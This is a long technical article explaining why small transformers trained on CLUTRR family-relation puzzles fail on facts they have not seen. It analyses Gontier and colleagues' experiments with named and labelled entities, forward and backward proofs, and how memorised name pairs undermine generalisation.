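# Why transformer language models fail on unseen facts when they combine relations

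## Kinship puzzles and the number of possible facts

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Most large ones are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. They learn from enormous amounts of text. Much of what they do well concerns people, places and events that this text describes often. It is less clear how they handle a question that combines familiar people and familiar relations in a pairing that never occurred in training.

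Researchers use the term systematic generalisation for the ability to solve new combinations of parts that the learner has met in other combinations. People do this without noticing. Anyone who knows what a sister is, and has heard of Florence and Gregorio, understands "Florence is Gregorio's sister" the first time they read it. Researchers have to test whether a network can do the same. Puzzles about family relations suit these tests because the parts are few enough to list and the experimenter knows exactly which combinations the training data contained.

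Gontier, Sinha and colleagues' *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020) includes one such puzzle. Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Florence is Gregorio's sister. Who is Florence to Betty?

Solving the puzzle by hand takes two steps. Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Florence is Gregorio's sister, so she is Betty's granddaughter. One could also conclude first that Florence is Natasha's sister and then bring in Betty, which gives the same answer in the same number of steps.

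The four people in the puzzle are entities, and "sister of" is a relation, a named link between two entities. A fact is an ordered triple of entity, relation and entity, such as (Florence, sister, Gregorio), which means that Florence is Gregorio's sister. A composition rule combines two relations into a third. For example, a granddaughter's brother is a grandson. A proof step applies a composition rule to two particular facts, and a proof is the whole sequence of steps. A level-k puzzle has k facts in its chain and k + 1 people, and takes k − 1 proof steps to solve. This puzzle is level 3 because a chain of three facts links Florence to Betty.

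The rule that a granddaughter's brother is a grandson applies to any family. A proof step applies that rule to particular people, such as Gregorio, Natasha and Betty. With a few hundred first names to choose from, the same rule yields millions of different proof steps.

### How CLUTRR makes a puzzle

The Betty puzzle comes from a generator, a program that produces as many family puzzles as a researcher wants. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) built it for *CLUTRR* (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning), a benchmark, or standard set of problems for comparing systems.

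The generator first creates a random family of people, each with a gender, and connects them as spouses and as parents and children. Its settings include the maximum number of children per person and the probability that a person marries. It then applies its composition rules repeatedly until the family graph (people as dots, relations as lines between them) also contains the siblings, grandparents, uncles and in-laws that follow from those first links. Finally, it picks a random fact from the graph as the target that the solver must infer.

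Next, the generator works backwards from the target to the clues, which is called backward chaining. If the target is (Florence, granddaughter, Betty), the generator replaces it with two facts that imply it under one of the rules, (Florence, sister, Gregorio) and (Gregorio, grandson, Betty). It then picks one of those two and replaces it the same way. In this example, it replaces (Gregorio, grandson, Betty) with (Gregorio, brother, Natasha) and (Natasha, granddaughter, Betty). Ordinary backward chaining stops as soon as it has a proof, but this version runs for a fixed number of rounds that depends on k, so that the chain ends up with exactly k facts. Each replacement adds one fact, so a chain of k facts takes k − 1 replacements, and the solver needs k − 1 proof steps to undo them.

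Finally, the generator writes the facts in English. It can use fixed sentence patterns, which produce statements such as "Florence is Gregorio's sister," or paraphrases by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Sinha and colleagues showed the workers one, two or three facts at a time and asked for a short story that mentioned all of them without giving away the implied one. They collected 6,016 stories, replaced the names with empty slots, and joined short stories to make longer ones. In a paraphrased version of the Betty puzzle, Gregorio takes his sister Florence to a baseball game, and Betty picks berries with her son's daughter. The solver has to extract the facts from the story before combining them.

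The paraphrases introduced errors. In a later post, *LLMs can sanitize annotations!*, the benchmark's lead author, Koustuv Sinha, described a story in which Henry is the father of Kathleen, Kathleen is the aunt of Howard, and Howard is the father of Wayne. The answer key lists Henry as Wayne's father, but he is Wayne's great-grandfather. Experiments that use the fixed sentences avoid this problem, which is one reason to trust them more as tests of reasoning rather than reading.

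People can solve the puzzles. Sinha and colleagues gave trained annotators puzzles from level 2 to level 6 with no time limit, and the annotators solved all of them, taking about six minutes per puzzle with pen and paper. Mechanical Turk workers under a time limit got 85% right at level 2 and 41% at level 6. So the stories contain everything a patient solver needs except the kinship rules, which the solver must already know or learn from examples.

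Sinha and colleagues wrote sixteen of them, without gender. Some are familiar:

- a child's child is a grandchild;
- a parent's child is a sibling;
- a parent's sibling is an uncle or aunt;
- a child's spouse is a child-in-law;
- a grandchild's sibling is a grandchild.

Two applications of the last of these are enough to solve the Betty puzzle. Natasha is a grandchild, so her sibling Gregorio is too, and therefore so is his sibling Florence. The generator then adds gender, turning "grandchild" into "grandson" for Gregorio and "granddaughter" for Florence.

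A few of the rules hold only in a simplified family. Under one rule, the grandparent of a person's child is that person's parent, but in a real family it could also be a parent-in-law. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies four compositions, involving step-relatives and in-laws, that have no single answer in real families. On the 2,307 questions that avoid them, the rules gave the right answer 2,306 times. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether a model has learned the benchmark's rules, but slightly unfair to a model that applies knowledge of real families.

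### Counting facts and counting rules

To write down a fact, one chooses a first person, a relation and a second person. With E entities and R relations there are about E × E × R ways of doing it. The version of the benchmark that Gontier and colleagues used has 272 first names and twenty relations, hence

272 × 272 × 20 = 1,479,680

possible facts. With only twenty names the same sum gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000.

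The larger figure is too high because it includes impossible facts. Only 5,440 of these relate a person to themselves, such as Florence being her own sister. Gender rules out far more. In these stories Florence is always a woman, so "Florence is Gregorio's brother" cannot occur, and whichever name comes first, half of the twenty relation words do not fit it. That leaves roughly 740,000 facts. The count for twenty neutral labels needs no such reduction, since a label can stand for a man in one puzzle and a woman in the next. The ratio between the two settings is therefore closer to 90 to 1 than to the 185 to 1 given by the raw counts.

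The number of possible proof steps grows faster than the number of possible facts, because each step involves three people. If there are E people and 62 gender-specific rules (derived below), there are about E × E × E × 62 possible steps.

| Names | Possible facts | Possible proof steps | Composition rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 496,000 | 62 |
| 272 | 1,479,680 | about 1.25 billion | 62 |

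Gendered names would cut the number of facts in the bottom row to about half and the number of proof steps to about a quarter. The last column would not change, and adding people to the family does not add rules to learn.

The benchmark's 62 rules come from sixteen gender-neutral ones. Fifteen of these split into four gendered versions each. For example, the rule for a child's child covers son's son, son's daughter, daughter's son and daughter's daughter. The rule for a child's spouse splits into only two, because in the benchmark's families a son has a wife and a daughter has a husband. The total is therefore 15 × 4 + 2 = 62. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) reports that a specially built attention layer, trained on the family graphs behind the stories, learned exactly these 62 rules.

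Other papers use longer lists of rules. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) gives a solver 92 handwritten rules. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) prints 98 rules that OpenAI's model GPT-4 learned on CLUTRR, in plain English, such as "Brother's daughter is niece." The totals differ partly because the lists cover different relations. For example, GPT-4's list includes a rule for a brother's wife, but the sixteen rules cannot produce the relation sister-in-law. Every list has fewer than a hundred rules, and no rule refers to a particular person.

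Changing the number of names in the puzzles helps show what a solver has learned. A solver that had learned the rules and could keep track of who is who within one story would do equally well with 20, 272 or 10,000 names. A solver that had instead learned which answers tend to go with familiar facts would get worse as names were added, because more of the facts would be new to it.

### What a test can hold out

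Even if the training puzzles mention Florence, Gregorio, Natasha and Betty many times and use every relation, the Betty puzzle can still be new to the model in several ways.

A test puzzle can be new in four ways. It may contain an unseen fact. For example, the model has seen Florence as somebody's sister and Gregorio with other sisters, but never (Florence, sister, Gregorio). The facts may all be familiar but a proof step new. For example, the model saw Gregorio as Natasha's brother in one puzzle and Natasha as Betty's granddaughter in another, but no training puzzle combined the two facts to make Gregorio Betty's grandson. The steps may all be familiar but never have appeared together in one proof. Finally, the puzzle's level may be new. Gontier and colleagues trained on levels 2, 4 and 6 and tested on levels 2 to 10. Levels 3 and 5 test interpolation between the training levels, and levels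 7 to 10 test extrapolation beyond them.

An unseen fact makes every proof step that uses it unseen, along with every proof that contains such a step. Old facts, however, can combine into new steps. A test on unseen facts therefore also tests unseen proof steps and unseen proofs, so a failure there does not by itself show that the unseen facts caused it. Showing that requires a comparison with a test in which the facts are old and the steps are new. The key number in each experiment is the fact overlap, the share of facts in the test set that also occurred in training.

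The CLUTRR team's 2019 experiments held out chains of relations without names, such as "sister of the brother of the granddaughter of." The team kept back 10% of the chains longer than two facts and 20% of the paraphrases, but trained on every individual rule. The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. In *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, an early version of the benchmark, Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) counted 20 distinct chains of three relations and 2,814 of seven, in families of three generations with three children to each parent. In the 2019 experiments, Sinha and colleagues treated names as placeholders and, before training, replaced each one with a token such as "@entity-3" from a small fixed pool. Gontier and colleagues put the names back to test how models handle new facts about people who had appeared in training.

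A model can also get a fact in two ways, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. An in-context fact is in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model. A stored fact is one that the model must recall from its weights, the numbers inside the network that training has adjusted. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf". The answer is not in the prompt; the model learned it from earlier text. To name the author's husband, a model would have to combine two facts, neither of which is in the prompt.

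Each CLUTRR puzzle states the family relations needed to solve it. The families are fictional, and the generator assigns names afresh for each story, so Florence may be Gregorio's sister in one puzzle and his aunt in the next. A model that has never read that Florence is Gregorio's sister still has all the information it needs, because the story states it. Failing on unseen facts is therefore rather odd, and the failure must come from how the model handles the sentence that states the fact.

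### How a transformer handles the sentence

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token as input to the network. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token. The embedding of "Florence" is the same in every sentence, and the network adds information about the token's position to it.

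The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks, from a dozen to a hundred or so in large models. The important part of each block is attention, through which the vector at one position takes in information from the positions before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call it at heart "a weighted sum of context vectors". From the vector at each position the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query q_i with the key k_j of every position j up to and including i:

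score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and d is their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights α_ij that add up to one, and the output for position i is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight α_ij. A high weight means that position i takes in a lot from position j. Each block has several such attention heads running side by side, each with its own weights, followed by a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. The block adds its results to the vector that came in, so what a position carries grows richer from block to block.

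After the last block, the network scores each vocabulary token by comparing the vector at the final position with that token's unembedding vector. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. During training, the network predicts each next token in existing text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts all the weights, including the embeddings, to make the correct tokens more probable.

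For the Betty puzzle, the prompt contains the three facts and the question, and the model should assign a high probability to "granddaughter" after "Florence is the". In one of its layers, it has to connect the Gregorio who has a sister with the Gregorio who has a sister called Natasha. The two mentions share an embedding, so a query computed from one can match a key computed from the other, and attention can then carry information between the two sentences. A name is useful in the puzzle almost only for showing which mentions refer to the same person. It also indicates gender, but the relation word already does that.

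In principle, then, the embedding of "Florence" only has to differ from the embeddings of the other names, and should otherwise work the same way. But the network has to learn from the training puzzles that names are interchangeable, even though each name has its own vector and appears with different other names. The vectors that represent Florence inside the model, from the embedding upwards, make up her entity representation. Training might make this representation work well for the facts in the training puzzles and badly for other facts.

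Gontier and colleagues found that models trained on puzzles with 272 named people failed on unseen facts, but did much better when twenty labels replaced the names. They suggested that the large number of names may have kept the models from learning good representations of each person, though they did not measure the representations. Since 272 embeddings are very few for a neural network, the difficulty would have to come from the hundreds of thousands of facts in which those embeddings take part. The question is therefore whether a large number of names makes so many facts possible that a transformer cannot learn a good representation of each person, and whether this keeps it from learning whatever depends on those representations, including how to handle unseen facts.

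## The test on named people

Gontier and colleagues found the failure on unseen facts while studying whether a transformer reasons better if it writes out a proof before it answers. The problem appeared in their first runs, before the main experiments, and they gave it one paragraph in the paper and a few pages of supplement. Angelard-Gontier (2023), the Gontier of the 2020 paper, reprinted both in a doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Reasoning with Transformer Language Models*, with the explanation essentially unchanged.

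Their standard transformer was small, with five blocks, three attention heads per block, 192 numbers per token and about 2.5 million weights. It started from random weights, so all its information about family relations came from the puzzles. Each training text consisted of a story, a question, a proof and an answer, each preceded by a marker, and the model learned to predict every next word throughout the text. In the test, it received the story and the question and had to write the proof and the answer.

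Separate models were trained on different kinds of proof. For the Betty puzzle, the short proof has two sentences, one showing that Gregorio is Betty's grandson and one showing that Florence is her granddaughter. The long proof combines every pair of facts it can until it reaches the answer, so it also includes the step showing that Florence is Natasha's sister. Another model, called the direct model below, was trained on texts with the word "none" in place of the proof, so it answered without giving a proof.

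A program splits the model's answer sentence into an entity, a relation and a second entity, and all three must match the answer key. A correct relation between the wrong people counts as an error, and so does a garbled sentence. This matters for interpreting later scores, some of which are lower than guessing would produce.

### The original split

Gontier and colleagues first used the puzzles as the generator produced them. The models got about 99% right on the three trained levels (2, 4 and 6) and about 0% on all the others. A limit on length cannot fully explain this, since the models failed on level 3 but succeeded on levels 4 and 6. Gontier and colleagues then counted how much of each test set had already appeared in training.

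| Level | Names seen in training | Facts seen | Proof steps seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | about 99% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 0.5% | 0% | about 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% | about 99% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 0.8% | 0% | about 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 99% |
| 7 | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0% | about 0% |
| 8 | 21.4% | 0.2% | 0% | about 0% |
| 9 | 31.0% | 0.1% | 0% | about 0% |
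| 10 | 31.0% | 0.4% | 0% | about 0% |

The test contained no new facts on the trained levels. On the other levels, more than 99% of the facts were new, but so were about 70% of the people. A name that is missing from the training data is never a correct output during training, so the model learns to give it almost no probability and can hardly produce a correct answer about that person. The zero scores are therefore weak evidence that the model fails on unseen facts as such.

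The generator should have kept test proofs out of the training data. It did so at levels 4 and 6, but at level 2, 99.6% of the test proofs had occurred in training. Part of the reason is that Sinha and colleagues advise against holding out chains of two facts, because a model needs them to learn the rules. This explains why the same relations recurred, but not why the same people recurred in them.

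The shares of known names in the table are all multiples of one forty-second (10, 15, 11, 9 and 13 out of 42), so each level probably had its own set of 42 names. If any relation could hold between any two of these people, 42 names would allow over a million different level-2 proofs, and 100,000 training stories could cover at most a tenth of them. For nearly all test proofs to be old, the stories must have come from a much smaller pool. A single family of 42 people would fit. It has at most 42 × 41 × 40 = 68,880 chains of three people, each with one fixed set of relations, and the benchmark has no name for many of those relations. The early generator also worked this way. Sinha and colleagues describe drawing chains from a family graph and generating more graphs only when the number of stories requires it.

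Florence has the same relation to Betty in every story about their family, so a model could learn the answer for each pair of people and ignore the story. This makes the 99% less impressive. Memorizing pairs would have produced the same score even at levels 4 and 6, where every test proof was new, so the score isn't evidence that the models combined old steps into new proofs.

### Familiar names, new facts

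Gontier and colleagues fixed the test by choosing its people from those in the training stories. At every level of the new test set, which they call Named, all the names and relations had occurred in training, but only 5.5% to 15.5% of the facts and at most 2.1% of the proof steps had. No test proof had occurred in training except at level 2, where each proof is a single step and 2.1% of them had.

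The test compared the models with a baseline that does no reasoning. The baseline looks up the two people in the question and answers with the relation that linked them most often in the training data.

| Level | Facts seen | Proof steps seen | Direct model | Short-proof model | Long-proof model | Most frequent relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 2.1% | 13.7% | 30.1% | 19.5% | 9.1% |
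| 3 | 5.5% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 1.3% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 9.9% | 6.9% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 6.4% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 9.6% | 1.8% | 20.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 1.4% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 14.6% |

The direct model averages 10.5% over the nine levels and the baseline 10.0%. Only ten of the twenty relation words fit the first person's gender, so guessing from gender alone would be right about 10% of the time, and the direct model does no better than that.

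The result at level 2 is the most damaging. A level-2 puzzle takes only one composition rule, and the model had trained on a great many puzzles of this length, so neither long chains nor unfamiliar lengths can explain why it answered only 13.7% correctly. The short-proof model answered 30.1% correctly, and about a third of its level-2 proofs were valid, meaning that each step followed a rule and used facts from the story or from an earlier step. Above level 2, almost no proofs were valid.

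From level 8 on, the models that write proofs score around 1% or less. That is well below guessing, so choosing the wrong relation can't be their only error. They must also be either naming the wrong people or failing to produce a proper answer sentence. The published figures do not separate these two errors.

### With the proof in the prompt

In another test, Gontier and colleagues also gave the models the correct proof. Both the short and long proofs end with the answer in almost the words the model has to write, such as "then Florence is a granddaughter of Betty".

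| Level | Short-proof model, given the true proof | Long-proof model, given the true proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.1% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| 6 | 58.7% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| 8 | 0% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.0% |

A model could score 100% on this test without having learned any of the composition rules, because the proof in the prompt already applies them. The model would only have to find the last step of the proof and repeat the relation there. Ignorance of the rules therefore cannot explain the failures on this test, and any explanation of the failure on named puzzles has to cover a task as simple as repeating a word from the prompt.

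A conference reviewer of the paper by Gontier and colleagues called the failure on new facts a major limitation. The reviewer pointed out that a model given a forward proof only has to find its last sentence and extract the answer, and asked, "Why is this not easy for the model to do?"

Part of the reason is the answer's position in the text. Based on the same kind of failure in their main experiments, Gontier and colleagues suspect that their transformers learned where the answer appears and cannot copy it from a position where it never appeared in training. The short-proof model's scores fit this explanation well. At level 3, the answer falls between its usual positions for levels 2 and 4, and accuracy is 9%, compared with 72% and 60% at those levels. Beyond level 6, the answer comes later than it ever did in training, and accuracy drops to zero. The long-proof model remains accurate at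 level 7, presumably because long proofs vary more in length and the answers in its training texts were more spread out.

The position of the answer cannot explain the errors at the trained levels. At level 2 the answer is in the same position as in training, yet the short-proof model gets 28% wrong, and at levels 4 and 6 it gets about 40% wrong. The names, relations and lengths all occurred in training, and only the facts and the steps built from them are new. The long-proof model does much worse at the same levels. This is hard to explain under any interpretation, though its proofs contain more inferred facts and so more places to copy from by mistake.

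### The conjecture

Gontier and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of names, which creates a "combinatorially large number of possible facts", about 1.5 million. The model may therefore "not be able to learn how to represent each entity effectively", which would reduce its chances of learning "higher-order structures such as unseen facts".

The number of possible facts grows with the square of the number of people, so a training set of any practical size shows each person in only some of the facts that could involve them. The model may then represent that person poorly. Steps and proofs are built from facts about people, so a poor representation would affect them too.

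The middle step is uncertain and needs evidence, because it does not follow from the count. A learner can see a person in a tenth of all possible situations and still learn who the person is. Gontier and colleagues did not examine the vectors for the names or vary the number of names while holding the share of seen facts constant.

One version of the conjecture, that the model saw each name too rarely, is easy to rule out. The calculation needs the size of the training set. Gontier and colleagues report 300,000 training stories for their main experiments but give no separate figure for the Named set. *Does Entity Abstraction Help Generative Transformers Reason?* (Gontier, Reddy and Pal, 2022) used the same levels and the same kind of split with named people, and reports 300,000 training stories and a fact overlap of 9.58%. The fact overlap in the Named test averages 9.3% over its nine levels,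 so the two sets are probably the same or were made the same way.

If the three training levels each supplied 100,000 stories, with three, five and seven people per story respectively, the stories had 1.5 million places for names. Each of the 272 names would then appear in about 5,500 stories. Names are not rare in this data, so if the model represents Florence badly, the cause must be the people she appeared with in training.

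### Why so few facts recur

The low overlap itself needs explaining. The 300,000 stories state about 1.2 million facts (two, four or six each), and the proofs add 900,000 inferred ones. After allowing for gender there are only about 740,000 possible facts. If the generator had drawn the facts evenly and independently, the chance that a given fact occurs at least once among N draws from M possibilities would be about

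1 − e^(−N/M)

With N = 1.2 million and M = 740,000, this is 80%. Counting the inferred facts raises it to 94%, and even with the uncorrected count of 1.48 million possible facts it is 56%. Gontier and colleagues measured between 5.5% and 15.5%.

They said they wanted new facts in the test set, but a filter that removed the old ones would have reduced the overlap to zero. The more likely cause is the one that produced the original split. The generator takes many stories from each family before it makes another, so the same facts appear repeatedly in training and most possible facts never appear.

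If the test facts are spread evenly over the 740,000 possibilities, an overlap of 9.3% means that training contained about 69,000 different facts, each stated in a story about 17 times on average. There are 272 × 271 = 73,712 ordered pairs of names, so the training data held roughly one relation per pair on average. This estimate is rough because some relations are more common than others, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

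If so, the training data encouraged a habit that hurt the model in the test. When Florence is nearly always Betty's niece in the training stories, a model can predict the word "niece" from the two names alone. Memorizing this takes little of the network's capacity. A choice among ten relations takes a little over three bits, so all the pairs take about 230,000 bits, and the network has 2.5 million weights. The model would then recall how Florence and Betty are related instead of reading it in the story. In the test, the story may make Florence Betty's granddaughter, and the memorized relation then interferes with the correct answer.

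Sinha and colleagues prevented this in their own experiments by replacing the names with placeholders and freezing the placeholders' vectors, so that training could not store information about a person in them. In the Named test, training can change the names' vectors, and the names correlate with the answers as long as the stories come from the same families.

Gontier and colleagues conjecture that the trouble comes from the number of people, which makes the number of possible facts so large. The estimate above points to a related cause, that the training stories used so few of those facts. By that estimate, a generator that drew a new family for every story would have covered most of them with the same 272 names and 300,000 stories. Nobody seems to have run that experiment.

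### Other explanations for the failure

Memorising pairs would explain the direct model's results fairly well. The model scores about the same as the most-frequent-relation baseline, and between levels 2 and 8 their scores rise and fall roughly together, with both lowest at level 3 and highest at level 7. This is weak evidence, because the answers at some levels may be easier to guess. A better check would be the baseline's accuracy on the training stories. If it were near 100%, the direct model could have fitted those stories by memorising pairs alone. Gontier and colleagues report neither this figure nor how well the models did on the training stories, so the direct model may never have learned the task.

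The short-proof model cannot have relied on pairs alone, so it uses the text to some extent. At level 2 it beats the baseline by 21 points, and by 63 points when the prompt includes the true proof.

Beyond level 6, failed copying is enough to explain the short-proof model's errors, without any theory about rules or entities, because the model fails even when it is given the answer. At levels 4 and 6, it copies a given answer correctly about 60% of the time but gets only 14% and 12% when it has to write the proof itself. Most of the loss at these levels occurs before it copies the answer, when it has to pick out the right facts and combine them. The direct model has no proof to copy from and scores close to a guesser, so it apparently repeats the names from the question well enough but chooses the relation almost at random.

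The model may also have been too small. Two of the conference reviewers were concerned about its number of layers or weights. It probably had enough room for the names, since 192 numbers per token are far more than needed to distinguish 272 names, but storing pairs may have been easier for a small network than learning a general way of tracking people through a story. Gontier and colleagues trained a network with 145 million weights, but only on puzzles with twenty labels in place of the names, so it remains unclear whether size was a problem on the named puzzles.

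The data rule out several explanations. Long chains are not the cause, given the scores at level 2. Unfamiliar names are not the cause either, since every name occurred in training, and thousands of times if the training set had its usual size. A failure to learn the composition rules cannot explain the errors that models still make when they have the proof, although they may have failed to learn the rules as well.

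Low fact overlap does not always cause failure either. In the 2022 experiment, Gontier and colleagues trained T5-small, a transformer that had already trained on a large amount of web text, on named puzzles. Only 9.58% of the test facts had appeared in the training puzzles, but the model answered all the level-2 questions and 84.4% of the level-3 questions correctly, and averaged 62.9% over levels 2 to 10. T5-small is also much larger and has a different design, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. But web text, unlike the training puzzles, puts the same first names into many different families.

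## The same puzzles with twenty labels instead of names

After the models failed on puzzles with named people, Gontier and colleagues ran all their main experiments on an easier version. They replaced each first name with one of twenty labels, drawn at random. Florence might be label 7 in one story, and somebody's grandfather might be label 7 in another. Twenty labels are enough for any story, since even a level-10 puzzle has only eleven people.

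The puzzles use twenty labels instead of names to limit the size of the training data. Covering every fact about 272 named people would have taken many more stories, while only 8,000 facts are possible with twenty labels. The training stories state 1.2 million facts, so each possible fact appears about 150 times on average. Every fact in the test had occurred in training, but many proof steps had not, and neither had any complete proof above level 2.

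| Level | Facts seen | Proof steps seen | Whole proofs seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 73.1% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 58.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 52.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 50.9% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 59.0% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 56.9% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 53.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 52.2% | 0% |

Level 2 has two different figures even though its proofs are a single step. This is presumably because a step counts as seen if it occurred anywhere in training, including within a level-6 proof, while a proof counts as seen only if some level-2 puzzle had exactly that proof.

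A conference reviewer of the paper by Gontier and colleagues asked why a model that had seen all the facts could not simply state the relation it already knew. It could not because the labels have no fixed relations. The training data contain about 790 questions for each ordered pair of labels, and the answers range over the whole list of relations. Remembering how label 7 was related to label 12 in an earlier story therefore doesn't help, and the model has to use the story it is given. A baseline that answers with the most frequent relation gets only 7% to 11% right.

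### Four ways to write a proof

On the named puzzles, the models wrote both short and long proofs forward, from the facts in the story to the answer. For the labelled puzzles, Gontier and colleagues also trained models on the same proofs with the sentences in reverse order.

The forward short proof of the Betty puzzle ends by concluding that Florence is Betty's granddaughter. The backward short proof starts with that conclusion, which follows because Florence is the sister of Gregorio, Betty's grandson. It then shows why Gregorio is Betty's grandson. The CLUTRR generator builds puzzles in this backward order.

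A model writing a forward proof can work in small steps and read its earlier conclusions back from the text. A model writing a backward proof must put the answer in its first sentence, together with an intermediate fact it has not yet derived. At level 6, this means working out the results of five proof steps inside the network before writing any of them down. The direct model must do the same, so in this respect the backward models are more like it than like the forward models.

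All five models had the same small design as in the named test, and Gontier and colleagues tested each on 10,000 puzzles per level.

### Trained lengths and the lengths between them

On stories made of fixed sentences, four of the five models solved most puzzles up to level 6, including those at levels 3 and 5, which they had never trained on. The forward long model got about 86% right at level 3, 88% at level 5 and 90% at level 6.

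These scores are too high for a model that can only repeat old proof steps. At level 3, each test proof has two steps, and 58% of the steps had appeared in training. If old and new steps are mixed at random, both steps are old in about a third of the puzzles. A level-3 chain can be solved in two orders, as the Betty puzzle can, and at least one order uses only old steps in at most 56% of the puzzles. The model scored 86%, so it often combined two familiar facts in a way it had not seen before. The direct model had even less to repeat, because its training texts contained no proofs.

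The forward short model was the exception, getting about 21% right at level 3, 16% at level 5 and 82% at level 6. It was trained on every fact as often as the other models were, so training on all the facts is not enough for a transformer to solve new combinations of them.

### Longer chains

Every model got worse quickly beyond level 6. At level 7, the backward short model answered about 89% correctly and the backward long model 83%, compared with 56% for the forward long model and 39% for the forward short one. Levels 8 to 10 were much harder.

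| Model | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75% | 49% | 20% |
| Backward short | 54% | 20% | 7% |
| Backward long | 39% | 17% | 5% |
| Forward long | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Forward short | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Most frequent relation | 8% | 7% | 8% |

By level 10 the proof-writing models do no better than the baseline, and only the direct model clearly beats it. In their conference slides, Gontier and colleagues conclude that generating a proof makes it harder to extrapolate. One reviewer found the direct model's lead "really worrying", asked what this model does and whether it reasons at all, and suggested tracking its attention. The published paper contains no such analysis. In its broader impact section, the researchers warn that users may get a "false sense of explainability" if models write proofs separately from the computation that produces the answer.

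According to the paper's abstract, long, exhaustive proofs lead to better generalisation than short ones. On fixed sentences, this is true by a large margin for forward proofs, but short backward proofs do better than long ones at every level from 7 to 10.

Gontier and colleagues also tested stories made from the crowd-written paraphrases, still with labels in place of names, which increased the vocabulary from 90 tokens to 1,800. The models failed at both interpolation and extrapolation, their accuracy fell steadily from level to level, and most of their proofs were invalid. Gontier and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of extracting relations from noisy text, and suggest that a larger model or more data might be needed.

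An earlier result from Sinha and colleagues, who made the benchmark, supports this. They trained four networks from scratch on stories with distracting facts added. The networks averaged 46% to 53% on crowd-written stories and 82% to 84% on simple fixed sentences. A graph network, which receives the family relations directly instead of text, averaged 82% in both cases. So most of the difficulty of the crowd-written stories comes from reading them.

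A second reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper objected that the fixed sentences amount to a list of triples with filler words between them, and called the paper's emphasis on natural language misleading. Gontier and colleagues conceded that generalisation was weaker on the crowd-written stories than on the fixed sentences, and moved those results from the appendix into the main text. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviewers' discussion, also found parts of the motivation potentially misleading on this point but judged the main claims sound.

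### Better answers from worse proofs

The backward models gave better answers than the forward models, but their proofs were mostly worse. Gontier and colleagues checked each proof with a program, using the same validity test as on the named puzzles.

| Model | Valid proofs, level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Correct answers, level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward short | 51% | 38% | 77% | 8% | 39% |
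| Backward short | 1% | 20% | 87% | 2% | 89% |
| Forward long | 65% | 75% | 78% | 27% | 56% |
| Backward long | 34% | 40% | 66% | 9% | 83% |

At level 7 the backward short model answered 89% of the questions correctly, but about 2% of its proofs were valid. The researchers told a reviewer that a model is more likely to get its first proof step right than its last. In a backward proof the first step contains the answer, so a model that gets this step right can copy the answer from it even if later steps are wrong. In a forward proof the answer comes last, so errors in earlier steps can affect it.

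Part of the gap in validity may come from the way the program scores proofs. If a forward proof stops too early, each step still follows from what came before. If a backward proof stops too early, it leaves an intermediate fact unproved, which makes the whole proof invalid. A model that has only written proofs of one, three or five steps is likely to write the wrong number of steps at level 3, which needs two, and this error lowers the backward model's validity score more. The results at level 6, a trained length, fit this explanation, because the backward short model wrote more valid proofs there than the forward short model did. Backward short proofs are therefore harder to write mainly at unfamiliar lengths.

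The forward short model had the opposite problem. At level 3, about half its proofs were valid, but only 21% of its answers were correct. Some of the valid proofs may have stopped before reaching the answer. In others, the model probably wrote the answer in the proof and then failed to repeat it.

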